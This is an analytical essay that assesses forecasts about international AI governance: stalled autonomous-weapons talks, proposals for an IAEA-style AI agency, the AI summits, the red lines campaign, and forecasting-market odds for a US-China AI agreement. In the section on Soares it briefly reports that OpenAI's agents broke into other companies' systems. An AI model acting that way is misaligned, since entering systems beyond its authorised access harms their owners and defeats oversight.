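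The conference on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a binding agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that, as a compromise, government experts will have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Tegmark complained that states had decided it was enough to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

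Guterres called in 2025 for states to conclude a treaty by 2026, but an Associated Press article in the Jamaica Gleaner describes 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations. States now have no realistic chance of concluding a treaty by then. They came closer to launching negotiations, since drafting an instrument is much like negotiating one, but they refused to commit to a treaty.

#### Weaker promises did not attract the major powers either

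Governments have also held summits on the responsible use of military AI, where they sign principles with no legal force. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a plan of action. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did, according to the Greek site InfoCom (2026). The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to fall behind their rivals.

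The United States has also voted against a rule it had already accepted elsewhere. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with the United States, Russia, Britain and France among those against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Biden had made much the same commitment with Xi in Lima a year earlier, and Britain and France also say that people will control their nuclear weapons. The change of American president may explain part of the US vote. But because the United States, Britain and France all voted against a principle they profess, they probably objected to the UN demanding it, or to the wording.

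### An international agency for AI

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, to inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and test whether developers were following safety standards. Governments often fail to build what they need, so this was not a prediction that such an agency would exist. The proposal also gave no date.

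Governments have since created several AI bodies, but none of them has inspectors.

| Body | Status | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN) | Published its first thematic brief in September 2026 | Assesses the evidence on AI's benefits and risks |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance (UN) | First met in July 2026 | Gives all governments a place to discuss AI |
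| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), led by China | Founded in July 2026 by 29 countries | Promotes AI development and governance, with an emphasis on poorer countries |
| New institution proposed by Finland and Norway | Does not exist | Would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain capabilities |

WAICO is based in Shanghai. Its founding agreement says AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil, and that China set up the organisation outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless attended the signing. At the conference where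 China launched WAICO, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

So far, WAICO resembles the part of the IAEA that helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Such help may attract members, but it does not include the inspections that OpenAI's leaders had in mind. China is the only leading AI developer among the founders named in these reports.

The proposal from Finland and Norway is closer to OpenAI's. On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders called on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.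 The signatories did not say which capabilities would trigger a meeting of states, or who would do the verification.

Two months later, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had explained beforehand that the framework would help countries build their own safety systems and would not be a treaty or a regulation. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to the framework. Guterres leaves office this month, so his successor will have to pursue the framework, which is due in November 2027.

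The nuclear precedent suggests some patience. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was established in July 1957, just over three and a half years later. About as much time has passed since OpenAI's proposal. But by this stage governments had negotiated the IAEA's founding statute, whereas supporters of an AI institution have only agreed to explore one. The IAEA's most thorough inspections began only after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, more than a decade after the agency opened. An AI agency that developed at the same pace would begin comparable inspections long after most AI company heads expect AGI.

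### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, recognising that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreeing to work together on the risks. Sim's *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation* reported that analysts thought the declaration could lead the two countries to cooperate on regulating AI despite their rivalry. Richard Ghiasy of the Leiden Asia Centre called AI regulation "low-hanging fruit" and said that Biden and Xi would probably discuss it when they met.

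Ghiasy was right about the meeting. Biden and Xi discussed AI in California later that month and agreed to hold official talks. The wider hope for cooperation on regulation is harder to judge because the analysts said what the declaration "could" allow and gave no date. The later summits show that governments have achieved little of this cooperation.

| Summit | Who signed the main text | United States | China | Main subject |
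|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Risks from frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Did not sign | Signed | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed | Access to AI and its economic benefits |

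In Seoul, the ministers planned to work on shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris. Such thresholds could have become a joint standard, because they would have defined when a model was too dangerous to release without further safeguards. But the Paris statement contained none. Sixteen companies had promised in Seoul that each would set its own thresholds.

The United States and China again endorsed the same declaration in New Delhi. It had 88 endorsements at first, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The declaration's section on security recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and a voluntary collection of tools and tests, according to the text in Mint's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by 88 nations* (2026). Fortune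 (2026) judged the summit stronger on investment than on binding commitments.

Since Bletchley, the summits have gained signatories while their focus has moved from the dangers of frontier models to access and growth. A government that dislikes safety rules can easily endorse a declaration about the benefits of AI. The Bletchley declaration was not binding either, so the change in focus did not remove any binding rules. The hope of cooperation was partly right. The United States and China still sign some of the same texts and have held their own talks, but after three years the summits have not produced a common rule.

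#### Similar rules without a summit

Countries may have converged more in their national laws than at the summits. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, points out that several countries use similar amounts of training computation to identify the most powerful models. South Korea's law uses roughly 10^26 FLOP as a reference point, a Chinese framework has a special tier near the same level, and two American lawmakers released a draft bill in June with a comparable threshold. The article finds similar agreement on requiring companies to report serious incidents.

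This evidence is weaker than it looks because the American bill is only a draft and the Chinese safety framework is voluntary. Two governments can also choose the same threshold but require very different things of the models above it. The article also promotes a report that calls for a global agreement. Still, if the rules keep converging, someone who expected parallel standards after Bletchley will have been more accurate than someone who expected a summit to write them.

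### Red lines by the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) urges governments to agree on red lines for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society run the campaign, which more than 200 prominent people backed in September 2025. It now has more than 300 prominent supporters, including Tegmark, Hinton, Hendrycks and Kokotajlo, the Chinese government advisers Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zhipu also signed, under its newer name, Z.ai.

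The campaign does not endorse a particular list. Its examples include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, on systems that copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation, and on systems that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of them. A ban on unauthorised self-improvement would resemble parts of Tegmark's moratorium, because it would restrict what companies may develop as well as what they may sell.

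The organisers suggested that states could endorse the first red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and that the UN's Global Dialogue could agree on a clearer set in July. By the end of the year, a UN resolution would invite negotiations on a treaty, or a group of willing states would start them.

The campaign wanted an enforceable agreement in place by the end of 2026, but even if every step of its plan had succeeded, governments would only have been starting to negotiate by then. The organisers chose 2026 based on how soon they thought an agreement was necessary, rather than how soon they thought one was likely. They thought waiting would leave less room to act, and cited expert forecasts that AI might be able to spread across the internet by itself as early as late 2025, with 2027 as the middle estimate.

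The first step failed because the New Delhi declaration contained no red lines. The Finnish and Norwegian call in September came closest to the last step, but its signatories did not list prohibitions or launch treaty talks. In November, French President Emmanuel Macron launched another call in Paris, which seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed. They promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, but the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

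The campaign had more success in finding common concerns. It held six workshops in five countries over six months, and the organisers report that participants kept raising the same six dangers, including loss of control, cyberattacks and help with making weapons of mass destruction. But people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favour them, so their agreement is weak evidence about governments in general. The deadline for the goal is less than four weeks away, and governments will almost certainly miss it.

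### Predictions that cooperation would fail

The same rules apply to pessimistic predictions. Sweeping ones are easy to score because a single meeting refutes them. A prediction in January 2025 that the second Trump administration would hold no official AI talks with China would have looked right for well over a year, until the dialogue in September 2026 proved it wrong. A prediction in early 2023 that China would not join international discussions of AI safety would have failed within months, when China attended the Bletchley summit.

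Many real forecasts are more careful. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) argued that the two countries could still cooperate on the safety of frontier models, because neither wants advanced AI to act in ways its creators did not intend. But Werbach thought neither would give up dangerous uses with military or intelligence value, such as AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws. Both claims have been right so far. The dialogue and the incident channel of 2026 are examples of such cooperation, and neither government has given up those uses.

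Werbach also said that China's influence within international organisations was bound to grow as the Trump administration dismissed global governance. WAICO fits this prediction only loosely, because China created a new organisation instead of taking a larger role in an existing one.

Hinton's July 2025 forecast that countries were unlikely to cooperate on lethal autonomous weapons has also held up so far. The Geneva conference showed that most countries want to cooperate, so he was right mainly about the major military powers. If the next two years of drafting produce a binding treaty, that would be evidence against his forecast.

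Soares's October 2022 argument that warning shots would probably not change much has a more mixed record. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Gill told Goldberg that incidents like this had prompted the Bridgetown summit, and that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 in 2025. Governments responded, but they did not limit what companies may build, and the break-in was a mild accident by the standards Soares had in mind.

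Pessimists have an advantage when forecasts have no deadline, because a prediction that a treaty will never happen looks right until countries sign one.

### The results so far

| Statement | Deadline | Result by 5 December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (2015): governments should ban autonomous weapons | None | No ban | Never a prediction; goal not met |
| The same researchers: if a major power pushes ahead, such weapons will become cheap and common | None | In use in a few conflicts, but not widespread | Partly right |
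| Guterres (2023): states should conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons | 2026 | Two more years to draft an instrument that may not be binding | Never a prediction; goal almost certain to be missed |
| OpenAI's leaders (2023): the world will probably need an agency like the IAEA | "Eventually" | New UN and Chinese-led bodies, without inspectors | Never a prediction; goal not met |
| Ghiasy (2023): Biden and Xi will probably discuss AI regulation | Their November 2023 meeting | They discussed AI risks and agreed to official talks | Right |
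| Analysts after Bletchley (2023): the United States and China could cooperate on regulating AI | None | Talks and declarations, but no common rule | Partly right |
| Red lines campaign (2025): governments should agree on enforceable red lines | End of 2026 | No agreement | Never a prediction; goal almost certain to be missed |
| Guterres (2026): states should develop a common framework for AI risks | November 2027 | Only a call to begin discussions | Never a prediction; goal not yet due |
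| Soares (2022): warning shots probably won't change much | None | An incident channel, but no limits on development | Partly right |
| Hinton (2025): countries are unlikely to cooperate on autonomous weapons | None | Major military powers blocked binding rules | Right so far |
| Werbach (2025): cooperation on frontier safety is possible, but neither power will give up military uses | None | Talks and an incident channel, but no limits on military uses | Right so far |
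| Bessent (May 2026): the two countries will set up a protocol to keep advanced models from terrorists, according to GCSP | None | A dialogue and an incident channel, but no announced protocol | Not yet due |

None of the twelve statements counts as plainly wrong, because five were appeals or proposals and only one of the seven forecasts, Ghiasy's, had a date by which it could fail. Counting those five as forecasts would give advocates of AI treaties a much worse record than they deserve.

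### What the record can and cannot show

People most often misjudged how far governments would bind themselves. In all four cases, governments acted but did less than the advocates wanted. They agreed to draft a document on autonomous weapons without deciding whether it would be binding. They set up panels and forums but no inspection body, and they signed declarations and calls without accepting a common limit.

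Timing is harder to judge because advocates set firm dates in only two of the cases, the weapons treaty and the red lines. Both dates were too early. The weapons talks will now run until 2028, so a treaty would come at least two years late. Advocates have a reason to choose early dates, since a distant deadline puts little pressure on anyone, so a missed deadline is weak evidence that they forecast poorly.

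Coordination has gone better on participation than on depth of commitment, at least by number of signatories. That number roughly tripled from Bletchley to New Delhi, although the later figure includes international organisations. For a joint standard, the total matters less than whether the United States and China both sign, and they both signed only two of the four summit texts. China did not sign in Seoul and the United States did not sign in Paris, so a prediction that either country would reliably join or reliably refuse would have been wrong.

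These lessons rest on only four failures, which provide much less evidence than four independent ones would because they are connected. Guterres was behind both the weapons deadline and the Bridgetown appeal, and many of the same researchers signed both open letters. American reluctance weakened several of the efforts, so a single change in US policy might have altered most of the results.

People also tend to remember bold statements, such as a letter with thousands of signatures or a campaign with many Nobel laureates. Few will look up Ghiasy's modest remark about a presidential meeting, which came true. The four cases here have the same bias because they are famous. They leave out the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a binding treaty to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. China has not signed it, and it does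 not limit how capable a model may be, but a prediction that governments would write no binding AI treaty this decade would already be wrong.

The record also does not test the enforcement part of Tegmark's forecast. In the weapons talks, and to some extent in the call from Finland and Norway, many countries sought rules that the strongest powers did not want. Tegmark expects the strongest powers to impose rules on other countries, which no one has tried with AI. But his moratorium would require the United States and China to bind themselves too, and governments have fallen short of expectations most consistently when a rule would bind the countries leading the technology.

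## What probabilities do forecasters give?

Few people who predict a deal between the United States and China have given a probability, but users of two public forecasting websites, Metaculus and Manifold, have. Metaculus users enter probabilities, which the site combines into a community forecast and scores once the outcome is clear. Manifold users bet play money on "yes" or "no", and the market price serves as the probability. Both sites' figures date from July 2026 or earlier, before the presidents met in Washington and Shenzhen.

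### Treaties, limits and tests

In early June 2026, 144 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029. On a separate Metaculus question, 110 forecasters gave a 5% chance that the two countries would sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030.

Forecasters gave higher probabilities on older questions. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* concerns treaties signed by both countries. At the turn of 2025, its 19 forecasters gave a 35% chance of such a treaty before 2030. By August 2025, it had 26 forecasters and the probability had fallen to 26%, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a collection of related questions. A companion Metaculus question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), requires both countries to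 be party to the treaty. Its forecast fell from 19% to 16%.

Manifold has markets on more specific outcomes. *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* is about a common safety test, and *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* covers something close to the last step of Tegmark's forecast. *AI Singularity (props)* includes an agreement to restrict frontier AI research because of the risk of extinction.

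| Event | Deadline | Latest value | Forecasters or traders | Date of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | Before 2030 | 26% | 26 | August 2025 |
| Both are party to such a treaty | Before 2030 | 16% | 22 | August 2025 |
| They agree to limit frontier AI development | Before 2029 | 9% | 144 | June 2026 |
| They sign a treaty limiting AGI | Before 2030 | 5% | 110 | June 2026 |
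| They commit to a shared safety benchmark | End of 2027 | 25% | 0 | April 2026 |
| An international moratorium on frontier AGI | End of 2033 | 23% | 9 | March 2026 |
| They sign an agreement restricting frontier research over extinction risk | End of 2026 | 8% | 11 | May 2026 |

### How wording drives the numbers

Two days before Xi arrived in Washington, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that there was an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Someone who agreed with both judgements could reasonably give "a US-China AI deal" a high or low probability, depending on what counted as a deal.

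Small differences in a question's wording can change forecasts as much as large ones. The American president can sign a treaty, but the United States normally becomes a party only after two-thirds of the Senate consents. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 26% chance that both countries would sign a treaty by 2030 and a 16% chance that both would be party to one by then. For 2035, the forecasts were 40% and 25%. Taken literally, forecasters expected about two in five signed treaties not to bind both countries by the deadline. Each group of forecasters had fewer than 30 people, so part of the gap could be chance.

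The AGI treaty has a lower probability than the frontier agreement, even though its deadline is a year later. The frontier agreement is easier to reach because it can be less formal than a treaty and can set modest limits on frontier models without stopping anyone from building AGI. A treaty that only "monitors" AI development is easier still, because it could require governments to report large training runs without limiting them.

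Forecasters give a much higher probability when China does not have to take part. In July 2026, 86 forecasters gave a 35% chance of a yes to Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*, which requires at least three G7 countries to join. That is almost four times the probability given for a US-China limit by the same deadline. But the organisation would not have to limit anything, and the United States could stay out of it.

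The Manifold market on a moratorium would resolve "yes" if the United States, China, the European Union and Britain all adopted one. It would also resolve "yes" if a US-led coalition adopted one without China and threatened to enforce it on countries that refused, with sanctions and possibly cyber or military action. The 23% therefore includes both the chance that the United States and China restrain AI together and the chance that one tries to force the other to stop.

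The title of Manifold's question *Will China and the US become AI partners in 2026?* could also mislead readers. The question stood at 16% with 18 traders. It resolves "yes" if Washington lifts its export controls on top AI chips, or if major American and Chinese organisations announce that they will jointly develop a frontier language model. Neither would involve a safety rule, and both could speed up AI development.

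#### A strict test of a joint standard

The benchmark market comes closest to the fourth degree on the scale of cooperation, a joint test or threshold. To resolve "yes", it requires a joint statement that commits both countries to a specific, named set of tests or evaluation methods. A promise to develop one together counts only if the document includes technical details. The market would resolve "no" if the two governments only agreed to recognise each other's tests.

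The rules accept separate documents if the governments coordinate them and publish them within 24 hours of each other. The near-identical texts that followed the September summit might have met that requirement, but they would not have counted because they did not name a test. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would not count either, unless it led both governments to adopt the same method.

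Manifold users could also disagree about who has to approve the statement. The criteria require a cabinet-level official or a direct deputy, and give the secretaries of state and commerce and the national security adviser as American examples. Bessent, who has led the talks, is treasury secretary, which is not among the examples. Users could therefore dispute whether his approval was enough even if the two countries were already using a common test.

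### Thin markets

Nobody had traded in the benchmark market, so its 25% was only the opening price. An automated system that turns research papers into forecasting questions wrote the question and published its own forecast of 7% alongside it. Its explanation was that official talks existed and a shared fear of catastrophe could still produce an agreement on a named test, but that the United States emphasized AI dominance and shared technical standards were rarer than general statements.

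The 7% deserves more weight than the 25%, because it at least rests on an argument. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, and this is an ordinary question with a date and strict criteria. But those results usually come from specialised systems, and the general record of AI forecasters does not show how good this one is. This forecaster also made its forecast in April, before Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks.

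The moratorium market has nine traders, so a single enthusiast can move the price a long way, and it is not much more reliable than the benchmark market. The extinction-risk market looks too high compared with the Metaculus forecasts. Its 8% covered only about seven months, while the 9% for an agreement to limit frontier AI covered more than two and a half years. Traders have little reason to correct such a price. Someone who bought "no" at 92% in May could gain at most 9% in play money and would have to wait until the end of the year to collect it.

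### Putting the forecasts on the same timescale

Forecasts with different deadlines are easier to compare as yearly rates. If an event is equally likely to happen at any moment, its rate is:

rate = −ln(1 − P) / years

Here P is the probability, ln is the natural logarithm, and "years" is the time between the forecast and the deadline. The last column below shows how long an event would take to reach a 50% chance if the rate never changed.

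| Event | P | Years | Yearly rate | Years to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 26% | 4.4 | 6.8% | 10 |
| Agreement to limit frontier AI | 9% | 2.58 | 3.7% | 19 |
| Signed treaty limiting AGI | 5% | 3.58 | 1.4% | 48 |

The 26% probability for the broadest treaty is almost five times the probability for the AGI treaty. Wording probably explains much of the gap, since a reporting scheme could satisfy the first question and only a formal limit on AGI could satisfy the last. But the 26% is also ten months older and comes from a much smaller group, so it is unclear from the table how much of the gap is due to wording and how much to a general loss of confidence.

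As a group, forecasters lost confidence during 2025. Their original forecast of 35% implies an 8.6% chance each year. At that rate, the forecast would have fallen to about 32% by August because less time remained. It fell to 26%, which suggests that people had become more pessimistic or that newcomers to the question were more pessimistic than earlier forecasters.

The forecasters didn't expect the rate to stay constant. In August 2025 they gave the broad treaty a 40% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2040. This implies a rate of 6.8% a year until 2030, 4.2% from 2030 to 2035 and 3.6% from 2035 to 2040. They apparently thought that if the two countries signed anything, they would probably do it fairly soon.

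By the same arithmetic, with no news since June, the 9% probability of an agreement to limit frontier AI would have fallen to roughly 7% by early December. The new dialogue is a reason to go above 7%, but it is weak evidence of a coming limit on development because the specialists who spoke to VOA about it did not expect the two governments to discuss comprehensive AI governance.

Timing is a bigger problem for Tegmark's forecast than the low probabilities, because the rules must be in place before AGI is built. About 1,700 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of 30 May 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI, a standard that is easier to meet than Tegmark's definition of AGI. If the chance of an AGI-limiting treaty is 1.4% a year, the chance of one by that date is about 3%.

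### What has resolved so far

Forecasters put the chance that the United States and China would sign an AI treaty before 2025 at about 1%. The two countries did not sign or join one, an outcome that was easy to predict.

Metaculus's scores for the companion question, on being party to a treaty, show how little can be learned from the result. The community earned a baseline score of 98.2, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns zero. A correct "no" scores 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to "no", so anyone who gave "no" 99% throughout would have earned 98.5. The community's peer score, which compares forecasters with one another, was only 1.0 because nearly everyone had given the same answer.

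A single "no" result cannot show that 1% was the correct probability. If the true chance had been 5%, there would still have been no treaty 95% of the time. Someone who thinks a treaty is impossible and someone who expects one by 2030 could both have forecast 1% for 2025, so the result does not favour either view.

A smaller question resolved the same way. In a Metaculus contest for conditional forecasts, 11 people estimated a 1% chance of a US-China AI treaty if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5% chance if it did not. The United States did act against TikTok and no treaty followed, so the site scored the 1% forecast and cancelled the 5% forecast, whose condition was not met.

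### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. In the survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

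This question is closer to Tegmark's step of national standards than any treaty question, though it leaves out China and a single restriction would count. Washington's June order against Anthropic's models came two days after the survey closed. Under the question's strict wording, it did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

Hinton expects a disaster to make leaders take AI's dangers seriously, and the panel estimated how likely one is. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the experts put the chance that it comes by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16%, so even if every such disaster led to a treaty, they would add at most about 16 percentage points to the chance of one by 2031, though a less harmful incident could also frighten leaders.

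#### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

Foreign policy specialists are also doubtful. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026 for a survey about the world in 2035. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) reports that more than 80% of respondents expected AI governance to be more fragmented than coherent. On a scale where 100 means that all major countries follow common, enforced rules, the median answer was 29.

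Those answers are positions on a scale, so a score of 29 does not mean a 29% chance of common rules. One question in CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, was much closer to a forecast. It asked how likely it was that a binding treaty on frontier AI, with verification or enforcement comparable to the IAEA's, would be in force by 2035. Respondents chose from five options ranging from "very unlikely" to "very likely", but the written results do not include the breakdown.

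Respondents also had to suppose that a binding international framework existed by 2035 and say what had most likely driven it. More of them chose a US-China agreement than any other option. Because the question assumed that the framework existed, this result is not a prediction that the two countries will reach an agreement. Brandt and Segal's separate summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, calls a deal between them "a dim prospect".

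The same summary says that more than 70% of respondents consider a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. This overstates the result. The questionnaire asked how much each of several events would shift governance if it happened, not how likely each event was. More than 70% thought an accident would make governance more coherent.

CFR invited its own members and those of partner institutes to take the survey, and says that the sample is not statistically representative. Of the respondents who gave their details, 84% were based in North America and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific. The survey is therefore much better evidence of what American foreign policy circles expect than of what Chinese officials might agree to.

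#### An early workshop

In 2023, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute and Metaculus brought together about 20 forecasters and specialists to study ways of reducing AI risk. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and the organisers warned against treating the forecasts as authoritative.

One group's story of how the world might reach a lasting pause is more useful than the numbers. In it, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the United States then leads a campaign for a treaty banning the largest training runs. China, which is at least five years behind in the story, resists at first but joins because it would otherwise lose access to AI chips. The gap in late 2026 is much smaller, so China would be harder to persuade this way.

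### The named figures and the forecasters

Tegmark has given a probability for losing control of AI but none for the treaty he predicts, so his view can't be compared exactly with the forecasters'. His prediction in Lisbon sounds far more confident than a 5% forecast, but Metaculus users were given a deadline of the end of 2029, and he has not set one. A person could think the treaty probable eventually and still give it 5% by then.

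Sam Altman sounded just as confident before the September summit. "I don't think this is hard," he said of a deal between Trump and Xi, comparing it to a one-page document, according to the Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. He was describing how simple an agreement could be, not how likely the two leaders were to sign it.

In the same article, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai expected little beyond a statement of principles. Jiang thought each country might act on its own and perhaps share more information, but considered concrete joint measures unlikely without an accident or crisis. The governments went slightly further by agreeing to set up the incident channel, but Jiang's forecast was still much closer to the result than what a reader would have expected from Altman's remark.

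Some forecasts appear to disagree only because they assume different conditions. Oliver Guest gave a 40% chance of serious negotiations if leaders in both countries became deeply worried, which is compatible with a 9% chance of an agreement whether or not they do. Amodei called a global pause "unlikely", which is consistent with almost any of the numbers here.

Aschenbrenner expects China to accept American terms after the United States has taken a decisive lead. In June 2026, 49 forecasters on Metaculus expected the American lead to be only about two months at the start of 2027 on each of three measures of AI ability. If they are right, his condition is far from met, and the low probability of a deal follows from his argument.

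None of these questions covers binding national standards in both countries, the step on which the rest of Tegmark's sequence depends. A forecaster could give an AGI treaty a 5% chance and still expect both governments to require, before 2030, that their developers prove they can control their systems. To find out how likely forecasters think that step is, someone would have to ask them about Chinese and American law separately.
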